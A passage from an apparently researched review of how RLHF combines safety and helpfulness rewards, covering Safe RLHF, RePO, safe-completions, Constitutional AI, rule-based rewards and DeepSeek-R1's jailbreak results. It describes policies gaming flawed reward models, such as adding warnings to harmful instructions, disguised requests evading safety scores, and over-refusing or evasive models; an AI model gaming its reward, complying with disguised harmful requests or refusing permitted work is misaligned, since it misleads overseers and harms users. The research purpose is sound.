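C is the cost, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns a score gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The sign s is +1 if annotators marked the answer harmful and −1 if they marked it safe. The term with C(A) − C(B) is the usual comparison loss. The two terms with s compare each answer with an imaginary answer that is on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero.

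Suppose both answers are harmful, A more so than B, and the cost model gives A a cost of −1 and B a cost of −3. The order is right, so the comparison loss is only 0.13. But both costs should be positive, so the sign terms add 1.31 and 3.05. Training therefore pushes both costs up, although the comparison loss alone would lower B's.

Across three rounds of training, the cost models scored between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers on the correct side of zero. When Dai and colleagues instead used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. This suggests that the policy also benefits from learning which of two safe answers, or two harmful ones, is worse.

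The original aim was a cost of zero or less for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit t on the average:

maximise average R, subject to average C ≤ t

R is the score from the helpfulness reward model. The value of t was 0 in the first round and −3 in the two later rounds.

To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an adjustable price on harm. Each answer earns R − λ × C, so at any moment the reward is a weighted sum. The weight changes as training goes on:

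log λ(new) = log λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average C − t)

Here α sets how fast λ changes. In the third round, α was 0.04, the limit t was −3 and λ started at 1. If the average cost is then −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, and one update raises λ to about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, the update lowers λ to about 0.92. λ keeps rising while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below, so that training can concentrate on helpfulness again. This gives some protection against over-optimising harmlessness, the mistake that made Anthropic's early models evasive.

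Dai and colleagues compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 again judged the policies against Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF on helpfulness and safety combined.

This experiment is cleaner than the comparison with a single overall preference, because the policies differ mainly in how training combined the scores. The result is still a little surprising, because if λ settles at some value, the final objective is the same as a fixed sum with that weight, so in theory some fixed weight should do about as well. The seven fixed weights tested may not have included the right one, or changing the weight during training may help. Either would be a practical reason to prefer the multiplier,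 since finding a good fixed weight by trial and error takes many training runs.

The method remains a common starting point. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the limit on average cost as the standard objective for training a model to be helpful and safe, and also scores each answer as reward minus a multiplier times cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the same trade-off while the model answers, without changing its weights. Like a separate filter, this extra step protects a model with public weights only if the user chooses to run it.

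### How a safe average can hide harm

Suppose a policy answers two prompts, the first with a cost of −3 and the second with a cost of +2. The average cost is −0.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. A stricter limit doesn't remove the problem, since costs of −10 and +4 average −3.

This matters for jailbreaks because disguised requests may be a small part of the training prompts. If 95 answers have a cost score of −3 and five have a score of +10, the average is −2.35. The policy can therefore meet a limit of −2 by refusing the obvious requests very safely while still answering the disguised ones in full. The multiplier then falls, which reduces the penalty on those five answers.

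Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They demonstrated it with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the limit on average cost did not make the model safer.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). A safe answer then counts as zero, however safe it is, so it can't offset a harmful one. In the two-prompt example, the average becomes (0 + 2) / 2 = 1, which reveals the violation. In practice, RePO splits each batch of answers by cost. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus a penalty. The penalty's weight grows with every violation, up to a ceiling, and never falls.

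Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers according to the cost model | Safe answers according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
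| Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

A policy's average cost can hide how often it gives unsafe answers. In the Alpaca results, the two trained policies had similar average costs, but 9.4% of the Safe RLHF policy's answers were unsafe, compared with 3.9% of the RePO policy's. RePO also raised the average helpfulness score of both models, while Safe RLHF lowered it.

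The cost model probably overstates RePO's safety, because Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and testing. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe, perhaps partly because it judged a different set of prompts, but it also ranked RePO well ahead. For Alpaca, Peng and colleagues used a Safe RLHF policy that Dai and colleagues had released, so the two policies' training may have differed in more than the method. Peng and colleagues trained both Llama policies themselves, and the gap between those two was just as large.

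Another problem with an average is that a developer can only estimate it from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a safety margin that depends on how much the costs vary:

average C + K × standard deviation of C ≤ t

K is larger when the developer wants more confidence and smaller when there are more samples. After training the model, the method (HC-RLHF) tests its safety on held-out prompts. It calculates an upper bound on the average cost and returns no model if the bound exceeds the limit.

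If half of the answers have cost scores of −3 and half have +2, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5. With K at 0.3, the average plus K standard deviations is −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25, so the policy exceeds a limit of zero even though its average is below it. But K shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so the same policy would pass with enough data. The margin guards against a badly estimated average, and only incidentally against a few very harmful answers.

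In 30 trials with a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2-3B under five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the limits of −9 and −12. However, they ran only one trial at each limit. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts for harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 46%, tied 25% and lost 29%.

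The guarantee has two gaps that matter for jailbreaks. It assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as training prompts, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to evade detection. It also applies only to cost as the cost model measures it. They trained that model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's sign terms, so the loss does not tie a cost of zero to the boundary between safe and harmful.

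Other methods put extra weight on the worst answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort a policy's costs from lowest to highest and compare them, point by point, with the sorted costs of the starting model. The developer can choose which part of the range counts most. When they counted only the most harmful end, the cost model rated 97% of answers safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. When they weighted the whole range equally, it rated 92% safe, so the gain seems to come from focusing on the worst answers. However, the policy trained on only the most harmful end gave less helpful answers than Safe RLHF's.

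The advantage was smaller on HarmBench prompts, which were not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the policy trained on the most harmful end less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons, more harmful in 24.9% and equal in the rest. These rates varied by several points between training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A version that gave gradually more weight to worse answers did better, winning 28.0% of comparisons and losing 19.9%.

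In *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to each token, the word or piece of a word that a model writes at one step. They tested it on 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF project, with the language model DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. Their policy's harmlessness scores were higher and less varied than the last Safe RLHF policy's, especially on physical harm and pornography.

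The same difficulty arises in simulated robots. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines when training can control the worst cases without destroying performance on the task. For a chat model, refusing everything would be the equivalent of destroying performance.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI's safe-completions method, which it used for GPT-5, multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as:

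reward = H × S

The safety score S is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score H is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by explaining a refusal well and offering safe alternatives. An answer with an S of 0 gets no reward for helpfulness.

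The credit for indirect help is essential because without it, every refusal would score 0 for helpfulness and so get a reward of 0. A harmful answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.05 for safety would then get a higher reward, 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

Because the two scores are multiplied, halving the safety score halves the reward, whether the score falls from 1.0 to 0.5 or from 0.10 to 0.05. In a sum with equal weights, those two falls would lower the reward by 0.5 and 0.05. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the limits of the policy, but the product doesn't strictly enforce those limits. For example, an answer that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety gets a reward of 0.8, while one that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety gets only 0.7.

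OpenAI developed the method because refusal training had taught models to decide whether to answer based on the prompt's apparent intent. Its earlier o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material, but refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the question was phrased technically, and suggested safer ways to proceed. Training that penalises dangerous content in the answer should make an innocent-looking prompt less likely to elicit it.

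Yuan and colleagues tested this in two comparisons. In a controlled experiment, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini in the same way, except that one used refusal training and the other used safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded four answers to each.

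In the controlled experiment, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious prompts. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of a flat refusal. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

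People who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged the answers to another 2,000 prompts, which concerned illegal activity:

| Model | Share of answers judged safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The failures also became milder. The share of answers that people rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment, and it was half as large for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled experiment, the two versions were equally safe on these prompts, so the new training method may not be the main reason GPT-5 Thinking did better on them.

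These results are good for safe-completions as a whole, but they are weak evidence about multiplication itself. The method also changed the example answers that the model learned from before reinforcement learning, and no version combined the same two scores with a sum or a gate. The prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so they include naturally ambiguous requests but not an attacker who keeps adjusting a prompt until it works. Easier tests, such as OpenAI's standard set of disallowed requests, would not have been more informative. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 system card that its recent models score close to perfectly on that set, so it no longer shows small improvements.

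### One disguised request under each rule

Suppose a training prompt disguises a harmful request as a legitimate one, and the policy writes three answers. One complies in full, one refuses flatly, and one gives safe partial help, such as general background without the dangerous details. The table gives the reward for each answer under the gate, an equally weighted sum and the product. The last row repeats the full answer, but with a safety score of 0.70 instead of 0.05 because the safety reward model failed to detect the disguised harm.

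| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Gate, untagged prompt | Gate, tagged prompt | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.098 |
| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 0.540 |
| Full answer, misjudged | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 0.630 |

When the safety score is right, every rule ranks the full answer last. The untagged gate, the sum and the product all rank safe partial help first and the refusal second. The tagged gate ranks the refusal first, because its reward doesn't depend on how useful the answers are.

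When the safety score is wrong, the full answer ranks first under every rule except the tagged gate, and training makes the policy more likely to comply with prompts disguised in that way. The tagged gate ranks the full answer last because the answer's safety score, 0.70, is lower than those of the other two. But the gate works here only because somebody recognized the disguise and tagged the prompt.

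The rules differ in how large an error in the safety score must be for the full answer to win. Under the untagged gate, the full answer wins once its safety score reaches 0.15. Under the sum and the product, the score must exceed 0.60. Doubling the weight on safety in the sum raises that threshold to 0.75, and higher weights raise it further, but above a weight of 6.25 the flat refusal scores higher than safe partial help. Weighting safety more heavily can therefore make the reward more tolerant of errors in the safety score, but it also leads to more refusals.

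A limit on average cost gives no better protection against this mistake. If the cost model puts the full answer below zero, the answer counts as safe, and under Safe RLHF its negative cost may offset the cost of harmful answers elsewhere. RePO prevents this offsetting, but it trains on any answer with a cost below zero for helpfulness alone, as Llama 2's gate does on an untagged prompt, so with these scores it would also favour the full answer.

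## Safety scores from AI feedback and written rules

Meta and Anthropic at first paid people to label the data behind their safety scores. AI feedback can replace this human labeling in two ways. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares answers, and a reward model then learns from the comparisons. In two OpenAI methods from 2024, a model scores the policy's answers directly during reinforcement learning. The choice of method affects what a developer has to retrain when the policy changes.

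### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless model without human labels for harm. One reason was that Anthropic's earlier model was evasive, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. The team wrote 16 principles about harm, in what they call an ad hoc way, and used them in two stages.

The first stage produces examples for fine-tuning:

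1. A model trained only for helpfulness answers a red-team prompt, usually in a harmful way.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its own answer.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the harm.
4. The model repeats the critique and the rewrite with new principles, for four revisions in all.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

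In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app, criticises that answer as an invasion of privacy, and then rewrites it to advise against the idea. Bai and colleagues found that the first revision removed most of the harm and later ones had less effect. The critiques were often inaccurate, and for large models, skipping them made almost no difference to the harmlessness scores, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the instruction to rewrite.

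In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model with no safety training, takes the conversation, one principle and the two answers as input and picks answer A or B. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The researchers recorded the probability that the feedback model gave to each option, instead of only its choice. If q is the probability it gave to answer A, and P is the reward model's own Bradley–Terry probability that A is better, the loss is:

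loss = −q × log P − (1 − q) × log(1 − P)

This loss is lowest when P equals q. With q at 0.8, training moves the gap between the two scores towards log(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, whereas a label of 1 would keep widening it. The softer labels gave much better results. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6, which caps the target gap at 0.41. Without that limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

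Bai and colleagues then trained a reward model, which they call a hybrid preference model, on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The two sets had separate prompts, labels and labellers but trained the same reward model, so Constitutional AI provides evidence about AI labels but little about the value of a separate safety reward model.

### What the human comparisons tested

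Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message, and they chose the better answer. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a type of chess rating in which only the differences between scores have meaning. They used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. The models trained with AI feedback were significantly more harmless than those trained with human feedback, and they were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. They were also almost never evasive.

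However, the AI-feedback policies' lead can't be credited to the AI labels alone. The test favoured these policies because Bai and colleagues told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human-feedback policy had learned from older comparisons, made without that instruction, in which evasive refusals often won. Its harmlessness score even fell late in training, probably because its refusals became more evasive. It also started without the revised answers from the first stage, which the AI-feedback policies began with.

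The choice between AI and human feedback mattered less on a second measure. A model trained on red-teamers' ratings scored the harmfulness, from 0 to 4, of answers to 64 hand-picked red-team prompts. The scores fell during training for the AI-feedback policies and for the policy trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness, but rose for the policy trained on helpfulness alone.

The conversations had an advantage over a fixed list of prompts for testing jailbreaks, because the workers could see each answer and change their approach. But comparisons don't show how often a determined person gets the harmful answer from either model, and the study produced no attack success rate. Bai and colleagues listed robustness to red-teaming as an open problem. They hoped that training a model to explain its refusals would make it practical to train much harder against automated attacks,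 because such training would otherwise produce a model that refuses everything.

AI feedback didn't prevent over-optimisation either. Policies trained for too long responded harshly to users or included stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", in most answers to red-team prompts.

### Scoring one rule at a time

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" doesn't define harm, so the definition depends on the feedback model. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) sought tighter control over what OpenAI's models refuse and how they phrase refusals. Human annotators' judgments also had flaws. For example, some annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country.

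The method breaks the desired behaviour into simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology", "it criticises the user" or "it complies with some part of the request". Another language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true. Written rules then classify combinations of these statements as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable for each type of request. For example, a request for criminal advice should get a brief refusal, a message about self-harm should get a sympathetic refusal, and a request to classify a hateful text should get a full answer.

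The reward adds the rules to an ordinary helpfulness score:

total reward = H + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + … + wₙ × φₙ

H is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a probability based on the grader's judgements, and each w is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the type of request.

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts: an ideal one, some flawed ones and, where the prompt called for a refusal, one with the forbidden content. For each pair, the loss is:

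loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness reward model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. For the loss to be zero, the rules must score the refusal at least 2.5 higher than the harmful answer. The rules' score is a weighted sum, with weights fitted to one particular helpfulness reward model so that the rules outweigh its tendency to score compliance higher. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, compared with 68.1% for a much smaller one.

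Mu and colleagues compared the resulting policy with one trained on helpfulness alone and one trained on safety labels from experienced annotators. The first two columns show human evaluators' judgments. The last column shows the automatic grader's results on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Policy | Answers without forbidden content | Legitimate requests not refused | WildChat answers without forbidden content |
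|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The rules gave the best balance, as intended, but the human-labelled policy was safer. On the WildChat prompts, the rule-based policy produced forbidden content about 4% of the time and the human-labelled policy about 0.2%. Two other automatic graders ranked the policies in the same order, but with a smaller gap.

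None of these prompts came from an attack aimed at the policies. OpenAI also selected the WildChat prompts with a moderation model, so the test would not include a request disguised well enough to get past that model. The results support using written rules to reduce false refusals, but they don't measure how the rules affect jailbreaks.

### A grader that reads the safety rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a method that gives the written rules to the policy as well as to the reward model. OpenAI used it to train its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer. Training begins with a model that has learned only to be helpful. OpenAI adds the relevant safety rules to each prompt, and the model writes reasoning that refers to them. A reward model that is also given the rules filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and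 fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples, so that it learns to recall the rules unprompted. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the same reward model scores its answers.

In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the principles shape only the labels, and the policy learns them indirectly from which answers earn a reward. A policy that has learned the rule itself might apply it to kinds of requests missing from the training data. In an example from OpenAI, a user encodes a request for help avoiding the police and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. o1 decodes the request in its reasoning, identifies the trick, goes through the rules and refuses.

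OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now long superseded. It reported that o1 improved the trade-off between refusing jailbreak prompts from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and answering the harmless requests in XSTest, so the gain didn't come simply from refusing more. But these were finished models from three companies, and they differed in their data, their abilities and whether they reasoned before answering. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from a grader that reads the rules.

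Later work casts some doubt on how much the reasoning contributes to safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a model often stays strongly biased towards its initial decision, even when parts of its written reasoning look like real deliberation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model they started from.

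### DeepSeek-R1's two reward models

The Chinese company DeepSeek built separate reward models for its reasoning model R1 and published unusually frank jailbreak results. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used AI feedback for helpfulness, where Anthropic had used people. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. The researchers averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs with a clear winner, which left 66,000 pairs. They also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not just learn to prefer long ones.

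The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The paper doesn't specify whether people or a model assigned the labels. The safety reward model scores one answer at a time instead of comparing two. Its score covers the language model's reasoning as well as the final answer, while the helpfulness reward model's score covers only the final answer.

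As in TARS, each prompt belongs to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching reward model scores the answer.

To test jailbreaks, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English on 28 safety topics. They combined these at random with jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232, and GPT-4o judged the answers. They tested the DeepSeek models with and without an external filter. The figures for o1 and Claude reflect whatever filters OpenAI and Anthropic used.

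| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |

R1 had its own safety reward model and still gave unsafe answers to 86% of ready-made attacks, none of them tuned to R1. A separate safety reward model is therefore not enough. It is less clear whether it helped at all, because DeepSeek trained no version of R1 without one. V3 is the closest comparison because it was trained from the same base model, but most of the two models' later training differed.

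The safety training was also short. Of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, only the final 400 used the reward models, because longer training against them risked over-optimisation. Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks such as mathematics. They said that a policy can exploit such models, and that retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek therefore dealt with over-optimisation by stopping early, whereas Meta had kept retraining its reward models.

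Scoring the reasoning for safety didn't make it safe either. On HarmBench, R1 without its filter scored 58.0 out of 100 for safety when the graders saw only its final answers and 35.0 when they also saw its reasoning. The researchers attributed R1's low scores on this benchmark mainly to copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, reports that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and it presents some evidence that R1 is much less safe than V3. It also reports that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on models from Google and Meta.

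### What AI feedback changes for retraining

The most obvious change is the lower cost. At the prices Lambert estimates, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost more than $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model. A developer could buy dozens of rounds of AI labels for the price of one round of human labels. Bai and colleagues expected to automate the whole cycle, with fresh AI labels on the latest policy's answers each time, but left that for future work.

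Users are another cheap source of feedback, but a less suitable one for safety. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at Meta to predict which answers users would mark with a heart. It sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Meta combined it with a helpfulness reward model, weighted 0.7, and a safety reward model, weighted 0.3, both still trained on expert annotators' choices. Adding the heart score made the policy score worse on safety.

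Rules are also easier to change than data. The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety labels refused every legitimate request in their test. They traced this to the comparison data, where only a third of the legitimate prompts came with a low-rated refusal, so the reward model never properly learned that refusing could be wrong. They noticed the problem only after training the policy, and had to repair the data and train again. A developer can change a rule by editing its text, and the change applies to every answer from then on. Adding rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data made the resulting policy safer and cut its false refusals by 10%, without any new human comparisons.

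Using the grader directly also removes one reason to retrain. A reward model learns from an earlier policy's answers and may misjudge the new kinds of answer that a later policy gives. A grader that applies written rules isn't trained on an earlier policy's answers, though it can still misjudge unfamiliar ones. Constitutional AI still has this reason to retrain, because it trains an ordinary reward model on the AI's judgements.

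The main worry is that the judge and the policy may fail on the same requests. They often come from the same family of models, so a disguise that misleads one could mislead the other. Suppose human annotators and an AI judge each miss 10% of harmful answers, but the annotators miss them at random while the judge misses every answer with one kind of disguise. A reward model trained on the human labels will still learn that each kind of harmful answer is bad, because most of the labels for each kind are right. One trained on the AI labels will learn that the disguised kind is fine, and another round with the same judge will reinforce the error. Mu and colleagues warn that moving the judgement from people to models may magnify the models' biases, and suggest using some human data alongside the rules.

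DeepSeek's filter is some evidence that the problem is less severe than it sounds. The filter first checks the user's message against a list of keywords. It then has V3 compare any suspicious exchange with 11 written safety standards, which include a warning about jailbreaks. When V3 answered the jailbreak prompts, 36.4% of its answers were unsafe. When V3 also judged those answers, the share fell to 2.3%. The share of safe answers that weren't refusals fell only from 54.7% to 51.2%, so the filter wasn't just blocking everything. V3 was much better at recognising a harmful answer than at declining to write one, probably because a judge is given the finished answer and the rules.

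That is encouraging for AI feedback because it suggests that a developer could get some benefit from training a model on its own judgements. But the templates were not designed to cause errors by the judge, and the policy had not been trained to score well with it, as it would be in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o's labels determined which answers were unsafe, so any harm that both GPT-4o and V3 missed would count as a success.

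AI-generated labels also don't supply new attacks. Constitutional AI used 42,496 red-team prompts written by people and 140,335 more that a model wrote by imitating examples. If every round reuses prompts like these, the policy will learn nothing about a disguise that isn't among them, even if the judge labels every answer correctly. Bai and colleagues also warned that once developers no longer need people to label harmful conversations, they may release models that few people have observed closely.

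### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

By 2026, OpenAI was publishing more about how it attacked its models than about the rewards it used to train them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, credits new robustness training for making Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts for a fixed jailbreak test, and half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI tested Astra without its production filters. OpenAI also taught Astra to apply the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, by having Astra work through many varied examples.

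The Astra card's sections on training data, safe completions and jailbreaks don't explain how OpenAI calculates the reward for a safe answer. They leave out whether safety and helpfulness have separate reward models, how much of the judging is still done by people, and how often the graders change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning" but doesn't describe them. The card reports rates of safe completion but doesn't confirm that OpenAI still multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, as it did for GPT-5. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Astra's added resistance to jailbreaks came from better safety scores, training on more attacks, or a more capable model.

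## Retraining the reward models in rounds

In 2022 and 2023, Anthropic and Meta published much more about how they trained their reward models than OpenAI does now. Both retrained their reward models in rounds, and OpenAI had done something similar for InstructGPT. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) notes that OpenAI collected new answers from its best policy so far, had people label them and trained a new reward model on the results.

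### One round, step by step

Five things may change in a round:

1. The prompts: annotators write new ones, or the developer reuses old ones. Red-teamers can add attacks that they have just discovered. Meta's annotators began with fairly simple prompts and moved on to more complex ones.
2. The sampled answers: the latest policy answers the prompts. Meta also drew answers from the previous version, which showed whether the new one had become worse.
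3. The labels: people or a judging model compare the answers. The instructions for judging may change too, and Meta revised its safety guidelines as it identified new risks.
4. The reward models: the developer retrains them, usually on a mixture of new and old comparisons. With two reward models, it can retrain one and leave the other alone.
5. The policy: the developer trains it against the new reward models, starting either from the latest policy or from an earlier model. It may also switch to a different training algorithm.

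To isolate the effect of retraining the safety reward model, a developer would have to train two policies from the same starting model on the same prompts, one with the old safety reward model and one with the retrained one.

### Why a reward model goes out of date

A reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from, and training the policy makes its answers less similar to them. Suppose 200 answers in the first batch open with a warning, and 196 of those are safe. The safety reward model learns to give a high score to any answer with a warning, which is right 98% of the time. The policy then learns to add a warning to every answer, including full instructions for something harmful. If 60 of the next 200 answers with warnings are harmful, the same rule is right only 70% of the time. In the next round, annotators mark those 60 answers as unsafe, and the retrained reward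 model can learn to score what comes after the warning.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model trained on unlimited data from one policy can still be wrong about a later policy's answers. If the reward model can't reproduce human judgement exactly, training finds the best approximation for the answers in the data, and a different approximation may be best for the later policy's answers.

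Bai and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check the result. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the independent one. Larger reward models were more robust to over-optimisation.

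Bai and colleagues did not consider this test conclusive, because the two reward models could share the same errors. For example, if neither half of the data contains a certain jailbreak disguise, both models may miss it, and their scores will not diverge.

When crowdworkers compared versions of the policy from different points in training, the later versions improved less than the reward model had predicted. Much of the gap arose because the predictions were based on the policy adding one reply to a conversation that other models had written, whereas in the crowdworkers' chats the models being tested had also written all the earlier replies.

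A reward model can therefore go out of date because the policy has changed or because attackers have changed their methods. New answers to old prompts correct for changes in the policy, but correcting for new attack methods requires new prompts.

Anthropic's researchers also wrote two answers of their own to a question about US presidential elections. In one they said they didn't know, and in the other they gave a fluent explanation with subtle errors. Their reward models scored the second much higher. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because the reward models had been trained only on answers written by language models, and they conclude that the reward models are not robust to adversarial examples.

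### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues expected new data to improve the reward model most on high-scoring answers, where it had few examples. For about five weeks, they had crowdworkers talk to their best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch roughly once a week. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they used several versions of the policy at once.

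The table shows where their comparisons came from and how often the final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on test comparisons from each source.

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Original model with rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies from the weekly rounds | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

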